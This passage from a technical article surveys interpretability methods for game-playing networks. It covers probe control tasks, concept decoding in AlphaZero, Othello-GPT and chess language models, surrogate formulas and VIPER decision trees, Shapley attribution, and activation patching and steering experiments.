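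The remaining control replaced the concept with a random number for each position, and the scores were zero everywhere. This is reassuring about the procedure, because an overfitted probe would have scored below zero on new positions, and a probe trained on its test data might have scored above zero. But the control doesn't measure how much a probe could learn on its own. The random number for a new position is unrelated to the training data, so a probe that hadn't been trained on the test data couldn't have scored above zero.

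In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test of how well a probe can score by memorising a label for each word. They used probes on ELMo, a language model, to label each word in a sentence as one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be labelled an adverb. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, but a probe that has memorised the labels can score well because many of the same words appear in the test sentences. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

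| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

These probes score almost the same on the real task. The control task shows that the large non-linear probe can memorise almost any labelling of words, so its 97.3 per cent is weak evidence about ELMo. This is the main argument for linear probes, but simpler probes can score lower on harder tasks. When the task was to find which word in a sentence each word depends on, a non-linear probe reached 92.3 per cent and its simpler counterpart 89.0. Hewitt and Liang suspect that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure in a form the simpler probe can't extract.

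Hewitt and Liang also show why comparison with an untrained network can mislead when used alone. A linear probe was 96.6 per cent accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3 per cent accurate on an untrained version, so judging by accuracy, training had made almost no difference. But selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained one. They conclude that the probe on the untrained network relied largely on recognising individual words, and that the trained layer offered something more general.

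*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike language. The word "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for the control simply memorises each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a more awkward result for control tasks. Its method, which prompts the language model itself instead of fitting a separate classifier, scored 74.48 per cent on a control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real one. Judged by this gap, known as selectivity, it was the worst probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations may still contain the information needed to predict random labels. If the activations identify the word, they provide much of what a probe needs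 to predict its label.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing the accuracy score with the number of bits needed to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of fitting then scores worse, even if it ends up accurate. McGrath and colleagues list this among the methods that might improve on theirs.

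It isn't obvious how to design a control task for chess. Positions rarely recur, and the AlphaZero study removed the ones that did, so a probe has no equivalent of a vocabulary to memorise. A researcher could assign random labels to something that does recur, such as the king's square, and test how well a probe learns them.

### Why a high score is not proof

A probe might pass all these controls with an r² of 0.6, but McGrath and colleagues say there is no clear threshold above which a concept counts as present in the network. Choosing a number is also not the only difficulty.

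A probe's score can be too low for reasons unrelated to the network. If a layer marks the queen's square whenever the queen can be captured, a probe under a strict penalty may keep weights only for the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest. A score of 0.5 can mean that the probe is roughly right everywhere, or that it is exactly right in one kind of position and useless in another. In the second case, the researcher probably has the wrong definition of the concept and could find a better one by comparing the probe's successes with its failures. McGrath and colleagues give more weight to sharp jumps in a score between layers or checkpoints than to its absolute level, though they admit that this is a matter of intuition.

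A more serious problem is that a high score may reflect a different concept that usually accompanies the intended one. Suppose a layer encodes "a rook or queen can be captured" but not "the queen can be captured". In a balanced test set, the queen can be captured in half the positions. The broader concept is true in all of those and, say, in a tenth of the others, where only a rook can be captured. A probe that reads only the broader concept will then be right 95 per cent of the time and score 0.9. A probe that reads a real queen-capture encoding, but misses some squares because of the penalty, could easily score 0.9 as well.

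Testing a probe on new positions doesn't show whether it reads the target concept or a correlated one if those positions come from the same source as the training set. In human games, the two concepts coincide just as often in the test set as in the training set, so the correlated concept predicts the labels equally well in both. Selectivity doesn't help much either, because it measures the probe's capacity to memorise, and a probe can read the wrong concept without memorising anything. When a closely related property would give the same result, *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in saying that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

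The queen outliers look like an example of this. McGrath and colleagues fitted a probe to Stockfish's score, but it seems to have predicted something closer to the score after the exchange is over. The two scores differed only in a few positions in the middle of an exchange, so r² was still high. This suggests scoring the probe on positions where the intended concept and its likely alternatives have different values.

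Researchers can also design a control to test a specific rival explanation for a probe's success, as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does for language models. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed when the researchers patch it in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To rule that out, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same point in the reasoning, which kept the link between labels and position but removed any other link between labels and states. All 50 of the main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

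The same method would work in chess. The rival to the queen concept is that a rook or queen can be captured, so a researcher would shuffle the queen labels among positions where this is true, and separately among those where it is false. A probe that reads only the rival concept would do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. However, the researcher has to think of the rival concept before running the test. Interventions on the activations avoid some of this difficulty, but they test whether the policy uses an encoding, not what the encoding should be called.

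### Probes on later game networks

Research on Othello shows that the wording of a concept can greatly affect how easily it is decoded. Othello-GPT is a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from 20 million game transcripts. Its input is a list of moves such as "D3, E3", and nothing in it indicates that there is a board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how researchers first tried to decode each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had high error rates, while non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. These results suggested that the network encodes the board in some complicated form.

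Later researchers relabelled the pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent, and linear probes then worked. The two sets of labels contain the same information once you know whose turn it is. But converting "mine" to "black" requires reversing the answer on every other move, which a linear probe cannot do because it only computes a weighted sum. The earlier linear probes had therefore failed because of the researchers' labels, even though the network's encoding was simple. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that even non-linear probes failed on a network with random weights, so the probes were not computing the board state themselves. McGrath and colleagues had avoided the labelling problem with AlphaZero by defining their concepts from the perspective of the player to move, which is also how AlphaZero's input shows the board.

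*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) extends the analysis of the same network with a new probe. Standard probes treat "opponent's piece on D3" and "opponent's piece on E3" as unrelated concepts, each with its own weights. The new probe builds each concept from a part for the square and a part for the owner, so it shows how the encodings are related as well as what can be decoded.

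Other recent studies probe stronger or differently trained players. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) probes all 18 layers of the searchless chess transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained, using sparse probes among other methods, and also tests the network on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. The network learned from Stockfish's ratings of moves, so any human concepts in it could have come from Stockfish. AlphaZero remains the cleaner test of whether such concepts arise unaided. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses probes to look for concepts with several possible values in an agent that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Each value has its own list of weights, and the probe outputs the value with the highest weighted sum.

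Baselines still matter in this newer work. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) uses probes to decode the squares that future moves will involve. The probes work well for the first few moves and become less accurate further ahead. But in a random model used for comparison, accuracy was also notably higher for the first two moves, which the authors suggest may be due to common patterns in chess. Part of the trained network's score for those two moves may therefore not come from its training, so the later moves are a better test.

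*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) compares a language model before and after it practised a board game by reinforcement learning, or trial and reward. Both before and after the practice, probes could perfectly decode whose turn it was, how far the game had progressed and which moves were legal. For a harder concept, the strategic situation on the board, linear probes scored 0.686 before and 0.684 after, where 1 is a perfect score. A non-linear probe scored somewhat higher, with 0.75 before and 0.73 after. If the researchers had probed only the finished model, they might have concluded that it had learned these concepts by playing. In AlphaZero, by contrast, most of the concepts could not be decoded at the start but could be later, which is why the untrained network is so important to that study.

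## Can a learned policy be restated as a formula or as rules?

A probe predicts a concept from a network's activations. Researchers can also predict the network's output from concepts, using a surrogate, a simpler and readable model that imitates the network. A surrogate's fidelity is how closely it reproduces the network's outputs. A surrogate for a value function can be a formula like Shannon's, with a weight for each concept, but a surrogate for a whole policy needs rules that select an action.

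### A formula for AlphaZero's evaluation

McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value output, v, from a list of human concepts:

v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

Here c is the list of concept values for a position, w holds one weight per concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh, which is also the last step of AlphaZero's value head, turns any number into one between −1 and 1. It makes a given advantage change the forecast less when one side is already far ahead. If an extra pawn has a weight of 0.1 and an extra queen 0.9, a pawn raises the forecast from 0 to 0.10 in a level position, but only from 0.72 to 0.76 for a player already a queen up.

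The team fitted the formula separately to each checkpoint. They minimised the average absolute error because minimising the squared error systematically underestimated the value of the pieces.

One version used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. Dividing each piece's weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's value in pawns. By 128,000 training steps, AlphaZero's implied values had come close to those beginners learn.

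Another version used six of Stockfish's evaluation terms, rescaled to make their weights comparable. Material began to count at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. Space came late and had a low weight. Imbalance had a small negative weight and contributed almost nothing, perhaps because material already predicted most of what imbalance could add.

The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik described a similar order before he had seen these results. He studied 100 games from each of several matches between checkpoints. He thought the network at 16,000 steps lost games because it misjudged material, and that the network at 32,000 steps had largely overcome this fault. He saw king safety as the main difference between the networks at 32,000 and 64,000 steps. The agreement between his account and the results is some evidence that the weights reflect real changes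 in play.

But the weights describe only the best formula that these six terms allow. McGrath and colleagues discuss the weights without giving a figure for how much of AlphaZero's evaluation the formula captures, and the weights alone don't show this.

### The same formula for two versions of Stockfish

Pálsson and Björnsson do report fidelity in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. They used Stockfish 14.1, which still contained both the hand-written evaluation and the neural network, NNUE. For 100,000 positions, they computed the two evaluations and the thirteen terms of the hand-written one, then fitted a weighted sum of those terms to each evaluation.

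A weighted sum of the thirteen terms fitted the hand-written evaluation with an r² of 0.999. This was expected, because that evaluation is a sum of the same terms, but it confirms that the procedure works. For the network that succeeded it, r² was 0.497. The formula therefore missed about half the variation in the network's scores, and its typical error was about 70 per cent as large as their spread, even though the same terms had been enough to run a world-class engine. The unexplained variation could come from concepts that are not on the list, from familiar concepts computed differently, or from combinations that a sum cannot express, such as a bishop whose value depends on the pawns around it.

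### How Shapley values divide the credit

Pálsson and Björnsson also measured how much each term contributes to the fit. This is difficult when terms overlap, because two similar terms can each account for much of the same fit. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. The method adds the concepts to the surrogate one at a time, records how much each raises r², and averages each concept's result over every possible order.

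For example, suppose a surrogate that uses only material has an r² of 0.50, one that uses only imbalance has 0.30, and one that uses both has 0.56.

| Order | Credit to material | Credit to imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Material first | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| Imbalance first | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The two averages add up to 0.56, the r² of the full surrogate. If the concepts did not overlap, the full surrogate would reach 0.80. The overlap accounts for the 0.24 difference, and the method subtracts half of it from each concept.

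Because Shapley values average over the order in which concepts are added, they can give substantial credit to a concept the network doesn't use. Suppose the network ignores imbalance, so that adding it to material leaves r² at 0.50. Imbalance alone may still give an r² of 0.30, because it is correlated with material. Its contribution is then 0.30 when it is added first and 0 when it is added second, for a Shapley value of 0.15.

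Thirteen terms can be added in more than six billion orders, so Pálsson and Björnsson estimated the averages from a sample:

| Term | Network | Hand-written evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Other six terms together | 0.009 | 0.026 |
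| Total | 0.749 | 1.000 |

Each column should add up to the r² of its surrogate. The hand-written evaluation's column does, but the network's adds up to 0.749 instead of 0.497, and the paper does not explain the difference. Shares of the total may therefore be safer to compare than the raw values. Material accounts for 55 per cent of the network's total and 57 per cent of the hand-written evaluation's, which weakens the paper's conclusion that the network puts less weight on material. King safety still differs, at 2.5 per cent for the network and 8.6 per cent for the hand-written evaluation.

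How important a concept appears can also depend on the measure. Winnable matters less to the network than to the hand-written evaluation according to the surrogates' weights, but more according to Shapley values.

The surrogate measured only how well Stockfish's hand-written formula for king safety predicts the network's output, so the low figure doesn't mean that the network gives king safety little weight. The formula often overrates attacks on the king, and Pálsson and Björnsson conclude that the network assesses king safety better, in a way that doesn't correspond to the formula.

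The network also detects some threats that the hand-written evaluation leaves to the search. In one position, a white knight can move to f6 and attack the king and a rook at once. In another, both sides are racing to promote a pawn, and Black wins because the new queen gives check. A sum of the hand-written terms misses both threats, so it will imitate the network poorly in such positions. This may account for some of the missing half.

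McGrath and colleagues had linked similar abilities in AlphaZero to its training to predict moves as well as results. Stockfish's network learns only to evaluate positions, so these abilities can't require learning to predict moves. However, Pálsson and Björnsson found their examples by inspecting disagreements by hand, and did not measure how often the network detects or misses such threats.

### Do probing scores show which concepts matter?

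Pálsson (2024), in *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents*, tested whether concepts that are easier to decode matter more to the policy. For each concept, he trained one Stockfish network with the concept in its training data and one without it. He then had the two networks play each other and used the loss in Elo to measure the concept's importance. The concepts included an extra queen, the bishop pair and five pawns on dark squares.

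The correlation between probing score and importance was 0.69 for a linear probe and 0.73 for a neural one, which Pálsson calls moderate. Probing scores therefore account for about half of the variation in importance (the squared correlation). Even this is uncertain if he used only the six concepts he plots, because a correlation across six data points must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

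Pálsson got better results by comparing each concept's probing score in the normal network with its score in the network trained without it. The size of the drop correlated with importance at 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for the neural one. But this requires training a new network for each concept, which an inspector who has only the finished policy cannot do. The loss in Elo also measures how much worse a network plays if it never had the chance to learn the concept. Such a network may learn to compensate, so this loss is not quite the same as the concept's influence on the original network's choices.

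### Decision trees that imitate a policy

Unlike a value formula, a decision tree can specify which action the policy will choose. The tree is a branching series of simple tests. In the video game Pong, a test might be whether the ball is more than ten pixels above the paddle. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which specifies an action.

The obvious way to obtain a tree is to record a trained network's actions and fit a tree to them. The trouble is that a small mistake can take the tree into a situation that the network never got into, and for which there are no examples. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, address this with an algorithm called VIPER:

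1. Run the network and record the situations it meets and the actions it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree, and record what the network would have done in each situation the tree reaches.
4. Add these examples to the collection and fit a new tree, giving more weight to situations where a mistake would be costly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the tree that performs best.

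Most of this procedure comes from an earlier algorithm, DAGGER. VIPER adds the weighting in step 4. The weight of a situation s is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total to expect if action a comes first and the network then takes over. The minimum picks out the worst action. If the ball is far away, the network can recover from any single action, so the weight is close to zero. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the worst action loses a point and the weight is large.

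| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The trees lose nothing on the first three tasks and about 4 per cent on the last. The weighting also makes them much smaller than DAGGER's, which needed 7,967 nodes for a perfect score at Atari Pong. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still don't offer the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents acting together.

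The resulting trees can be hard to read. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, and so contains 385 rules. Anyone can follow the path to a single action, but few people could keep all 385 rules in mind and predict what the policy will do next. The half-cheetah tree has 4,879 leaves. Many of the nodes in these trees improve performance only slightly. In Atari Pong, a tree with 127 nodes already scored 20 out of 21.

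The concepts in these trees also came from the researchers. The Atari network worked from images of the screen, while the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. In chess, a tree that tested one square at a time would need a vast number of branches to express "the queen can be captured". Researchers could supply that concept as a ready-made test, but the tree could then use only the concepts they had thought to include.

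Trees also approximate some policies poorly, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree extracted from such a policy will perform badly.

### Short programs and chess tactics

A program can repeat an instruction until a condition changes, so it can express some policies more simply than a tree can. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) produced programs by imitating a trained network. According to Bastani and colleagues, neural networks outperformed these programs even on cart-pole, for which VIPER needed a tree of only three nodes.

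Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, wrote policies in Karel, a small teaching language for moving an agent around a grid. A Karel program might make the agent keep moving while the way ahead is clear and then turn left. They trained a transformer on 50,000 existing programs and used it to compose new ones for six tasks. Out of a maximum of 1.1, its best programs scored 1.1 for climbing stairs and 1.0 for finding a way through a maze, but only 0.23 for cleaning a house. The method scored about as well overall as an earlier one, but it tried at most 63 different programs per task, while the earlier one tried between 295 and 30,278. The results show what short programs can do, but they don't explain any existing policy, because the programs were built to earn rewards rather than to imitate a network.

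Chess tactics are a traditional vocabulary of short rules. *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics* (Krishnan and Martens, 2022) adapts seven patterns learned by a program from 1992, including the fork, the pin and the skewer, to suggest moves. Each is a logical rule with a few conditions. The fork rule suggests a move after which one piece attacks both the king and another piece.

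Seven chess rules were tested on 325,830 positions from online games. A rule's divergence measures how much worse its suggested moves are than an engine's best moves, by that engine's own evaluation. The fork rule applied in 32 per cent of positions. Its divergence from Stockfish 14 was 676, compared with 328 for random legal moves, and the other six rules also did worse than random. Measured against Maia, an engine trained to play like a human beginner, five of the seven rules did better than random.

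Forking is worse than moving at random, probably because the rule's definition doesn't require the forking piece to be safe from capture, so a player who forks whenever possible will lose many pieces. The measure may also exaggerate the gap, because it adds up the errors of as many as three suggestions per position, and the random baseline may have made only one. Either way, the rules are easy to read but omit most of what a player needs to know before using them.

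Krishnan and colleagues later learned similar rules from 1,297 moves by beginners, and these rules imitated beginners better than random moves did. Both papers appeared online in October 2026, but the work is older. The tactics paper has a 2022 copyright line, and the other cites nothing later than 2023. Neither paper extracts rules from a strong network, so neither provides a readable summary of how such a network plays chess.

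### Why an accurate surrogate can still mislead

Like a probe, a surrogate can rely on a concept that only correlates with the one the network uses. If the surrogate uses "a rook or queen can be captured" where the network responds to "the queen can be captured", the two could still agree in 99 per cent of test positions. An auditor who relied on the surrogate would mispredict the network in positions where a rook can be captured but the queen can't.

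Average agreement is also a poor measure of how much reward a policy loses when it disagrees with the expert. Bastani and colleagues show this with an artificial task in which an agent moves along a row of squares. To collect the main reward, the agent has to step down at one square near the left end, while a slightly smaller reward lies at the right end. With a time limit of 30 steps, a policy that always moves left disagrees with the expert only 1/30 of the time but gets no reward, because it never steps down. A policy that always moves right disagrees 29/30 of the time and gets almost the full reward.

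VIPER's weighting is designed to avoid the first kind of failure, but it makes the tree less suitable as an explanation. It puts little weight on copying the network's choices in states where the choice of action hardly affects the outcome. A tree can therefore match the network's score while often choosing different actions, so equal performance is not evidence of high fidelity.

The toy version of Pong provides a real example of a rare failure. The 31-node tree earned the maximum reward, and Bastani and colleagues then used an automatic solver to check whether it could ever lose. The solver found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The original network did not fail in that case, so anyone who read the tree as a description of the network would have been wrong about this fault. The network may also have faults that the tree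 lacks, and Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether it does.

Rare situations matter even more in a chess engine, because its search visits millions of positions that no sensible player would reach. If a surrogate replaced the network in that search, a single position it badly overrated could determine the move.

### Should the policy be readable from the start?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that researchers should avoid surrogates for important decisions because a simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere. If it were right in every case, it would be equivalent to the original, and people could use the explanation instead. She also disputes the common assumption that readable models have to be less accurate, especially when the inputs are already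 meaningful quantities.

VIPER's results support her on simple control tasks. Bastani and colleagues propose the tree mainly as a replacement for the network rather than an explanation of it, so its performance matters but its fidelity to the network does not. The tree's readability also helped them repair the fault in toy Pong. They found the part of the tree that caused the misses and added one test at the top to select a safer action in those cases. The solver then proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses.

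In complex games, nobody has built a readable policy that matches the strongest networks. Stockfish's hand-written evaluation came closest, but it was far weaker than the network. A readable replacement also wouldn't have helped McGrath and colleagues, who wanted to understand AlphaZero itself.

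## Is a decoded concept actually used?

Probes and surrogates measure correlation, so they cannot show that a policy uses the concepts they find. An intervention can show this. It changes only the concept's encoding, not the board, so the edit must have caused any difference in the output. McGrath and colleagues mention a study from the same period of an AlphaZero network for the board game Hex, which examined both the concepts the network represents and those it uses.

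### Ablation, activation patching and steering

An ablation removes a component of the network, such as a channel (one of the 256 grids of numbers in a layer of AlphaZero). The researcher sets the channel's activations to zero or to their average over many positions, runs the remaining layers, and measures how much worse the policy does. If performance drops, the policy was relying on something in that channel, but the drop doesn't show what. The channel might mark threatened rooks as well as threatened queens, or the later layers might respond badly to a grid of zeros they never normally receive.

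Removing a similar amount of the network elsewhere provides a useful comparison. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, did this with an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They had labelled 59 channels as recording future routes. When they erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, the agent's solve rate fell by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the 37 other channels. Erasing a random 37 of the route channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3 per cent, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference.

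A policy may still use a concept even if ablating it has no effect. Another component may hold a copy, or a backup may take over. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites earlier work on language models in which normally inactive components started to contribute once researchers removed another component.

Activation patching replaces a component's activations with those from another run. For the queen example, a researcher could do the following:

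1. Run the network on a position in which a bishop can take the queen, and note the probability of the capture.
2. Run it on a nearly identical position in which a pawn blocks the bishop, and save one component's activations.
3. Run the first position again with the saved activations in place of that component's own.

If the probability of the capture falls, the component carries some difference between the two positions that affects the choice. Patching has an advantage over inserting zeros because it uses values the network really produces. But the patch transfers every difference the component records, including the extra pawn, which might matter for other reasons. Repeating the test with many pairs, in which different pieces block different attackers, would make the capture itself a more convincing explanation.

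Researchers can also patch a single direction in the activations and leave the rest alone:

patched = a + (p′ − p)v

Here a is the component's activations in the current run, v is a unit vector, and p and p′ are how far the current and saved activations extend along v. If the patch has no effect, other components may carry the same information, or this component's contribution may be too small to change the output by itself.

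Steering adds a chosen amount of a direction, without a second run to set the amount:

steered = a + αv

The direction can come from a probe's weights, or from the average activations in positions where the concept is true minus the average where it is false. If adding α times the "queen can be captured" direction makes queen captures more likely, the later layers respond to that direction as its label predicts. This is weaker evidence about ordinary play, because the edit may move the activations further than any real position does. A failed edit is also hard to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, too small an α or a poor direction. In the Sokoban study, edits based on a probe for the agent's movements changed its action as intended in 20.7 per cent of cases, while direct edits to the corresponding channels did so in 53.2 per cent.

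### Editing the board inside Othello-GPT

An early test used Othello-GPT, the small language model that learned to predict legal Othello moves from transcripts. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a non-linear probe to read the board from the model's activations. They then picked a square, such as one with a white disc, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the disc as black. They had to repeat the edit at every layer from the fourth to the eighth, because later layers also use activations from earlier moves, which still reflected the real game.

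Changing one disc changes which moves are legal. If the edited board had N legal moves, Li and colleagues took the network's N highest-rated moves and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves left out. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so a single mistake counts as two errors.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) simplified the edit in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They relabelled the discs as "mine" and "yours", which raised the accuracy of linear probes from 75.0 to 99.6 per cent and gave each label a direction. They could then change a disc's owner, or erase the disc, by adding one direction at each layer. Both teams used 1,000 cases for each test.

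| Edit | Team | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | Li and colleagues | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour to make a board that legal play cannot reach | Li and colleagues | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour | Nanda and colleagues | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Nanda and colleagues | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the most convincing case. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network cannot have memorised which moves are legal there. It appears to work out legality at least partly from the encoded board.

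The network may have other ways of finding legal moves besides using the encoded board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move onwards, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the one at which their probes could read the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so a shortcut that ignores much of the board might be enough. Editing the encoded board still worked in these late positions, however, with an average of 0.11 errors. The team suggests that the network runs several mechanisms in parallel. A successful edit can therefore show that the network uses an encoding, but not that it relies only on that encoding.

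Interventions can also show which squares matter for a particular move. Li and colleagues edited each square in turn and recorded how far the move's probability fell. For the main network, trained on random legal games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. For a second network, trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned something about good play. This second network has been harder to edit. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that Nanda and colleagues had poor results when they tried their linear methods on a network trained on human games.

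In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report recovering the board layout without supervision with up to 99 per cent accuracy, and finding similar board features across the models. The encoding is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one network, but high decoding accuracy doesn't show that the models use it.

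### Piece positions and player skill in a chess model

Karvonen moved the experiment to chess games played by humans. He trained two language models, with 8 and 16 layers, to predict the next character in 16 million game records from the website Lichess. Nothing in the text indicated that there was a board. The larger model's moves were legal 99.8 per cent of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of a square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for probes on a model with random weights.

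In each of 5,000 positions, he found a piece that the model was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the activations, leaving the game record unchanged. He then sampled five moves from the model and checked whether they would be legal if the pawn were missing. With the edit, 92.0 per cent were legal, compared with 40.5 per cent without it. Most of the illegal moves made without the edit were moves of the supposedly missing piece.

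The edit seems to have emptied the square, as intended, although this result alone could mean only that the edit discouraged moves by that pawn. Only 85.4 per cent of the edited model's moves were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6 per cent must have been legal with the pawn gone and illegal with it there, such as moving a queen onto c2. The unedited model makes an illegal move about once in a thousand, too rarely to account for these moves.

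Karvonen also found that the model estimates how strong the players are. A linear probe could separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.3 per cent for the random model. One way he built a "skill" direction was to average the activations from 2,000 games by strong players and subtract the average from 2,000 games by weak ones. He then added or subtracted skill while the model played 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish 16. The 16-layer model won this share of its games:

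| Start of the game | No edit (%) | Skill added (%) | Skill subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |

The losses after subtraction are weak evidence, because almost any damage makes a player worse. Karvonen did keep the edits small enough that over 98 per cent of moves remained legal. The improvement from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent is much harder to explain as damage. Karvonen suggests that random opening moves make the game look like one between weak players, so the model predicts weak moves until the edit raises its estimate of the players' skill.

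Othello-GPT and Karvonen's chess model were trained to predict moves, not to win. Othello-GPT needed the board to predict legal moves, and the chess model needed the players' skill to predict what they would do next. A network like AlphaZero, which is trained to win, gains nothing from estimating a human player's rating, but it benefits greatly from encoding things that a predictor of random Othello moves can ignore. The experiments therefore show that interventions can work on game-playing networks, but not that the chess concepts decoded from AlphaZero affect its moves.

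### Redirecting a maze-solving policy

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million weights that receives a picture of a maze. In training, it earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right 5×5 squares. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

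A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels of 16×16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. By looking at pictures of these channels, the researchers found eleven with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether the policy used these channels, they replaced their activations with those from other mazes and looked at the policy's most probable action in 200 mazes, at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. That action changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

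This test measures how often the channels change the preferred action. The 40 per cent probably understates the channels' influence, since a new cheese location may require the same next step as the old one. The 11 per cent suggests that the channels also carry some information about other features of the maze.

The researchers could often steer the policy towards a chosen square of the maze by setting a single activation in channel 55, at the corresponding grid position, to 5.5. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and took the geometric mean of the policy's probabilities for the steps on the direct route. In 13×13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited only channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. This control was partial, since a policy that takes each correct step with probability 0.65 completes a ten-step route without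 a detour only about 1.3 per cent of the time. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the researchers concluded that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they had not found.

Mini and colleagues also tried steering with a "cheese vector", the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting this vector made the policy much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the policy to the corner, but subtracting it didn't repel the policy. If they had only tried adding the cheese vector, they might have wrongly concluded that the policy didn't use it.

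### Concepts that cannot change alone

These experiments edited things that can vary fairly independently, such as the owner of a disc or the location of the cheese, but many chess concepts can't. For example, if there is a white king on e1, a white queen on e2 and a black rook on e8, with nothing between the queen and the rook, the queen is pinned. It can move up the e-file, but leaving the file would expose the king to check. A researcher might want to know whether the policy uses the concept "the queen is free to leave the file".

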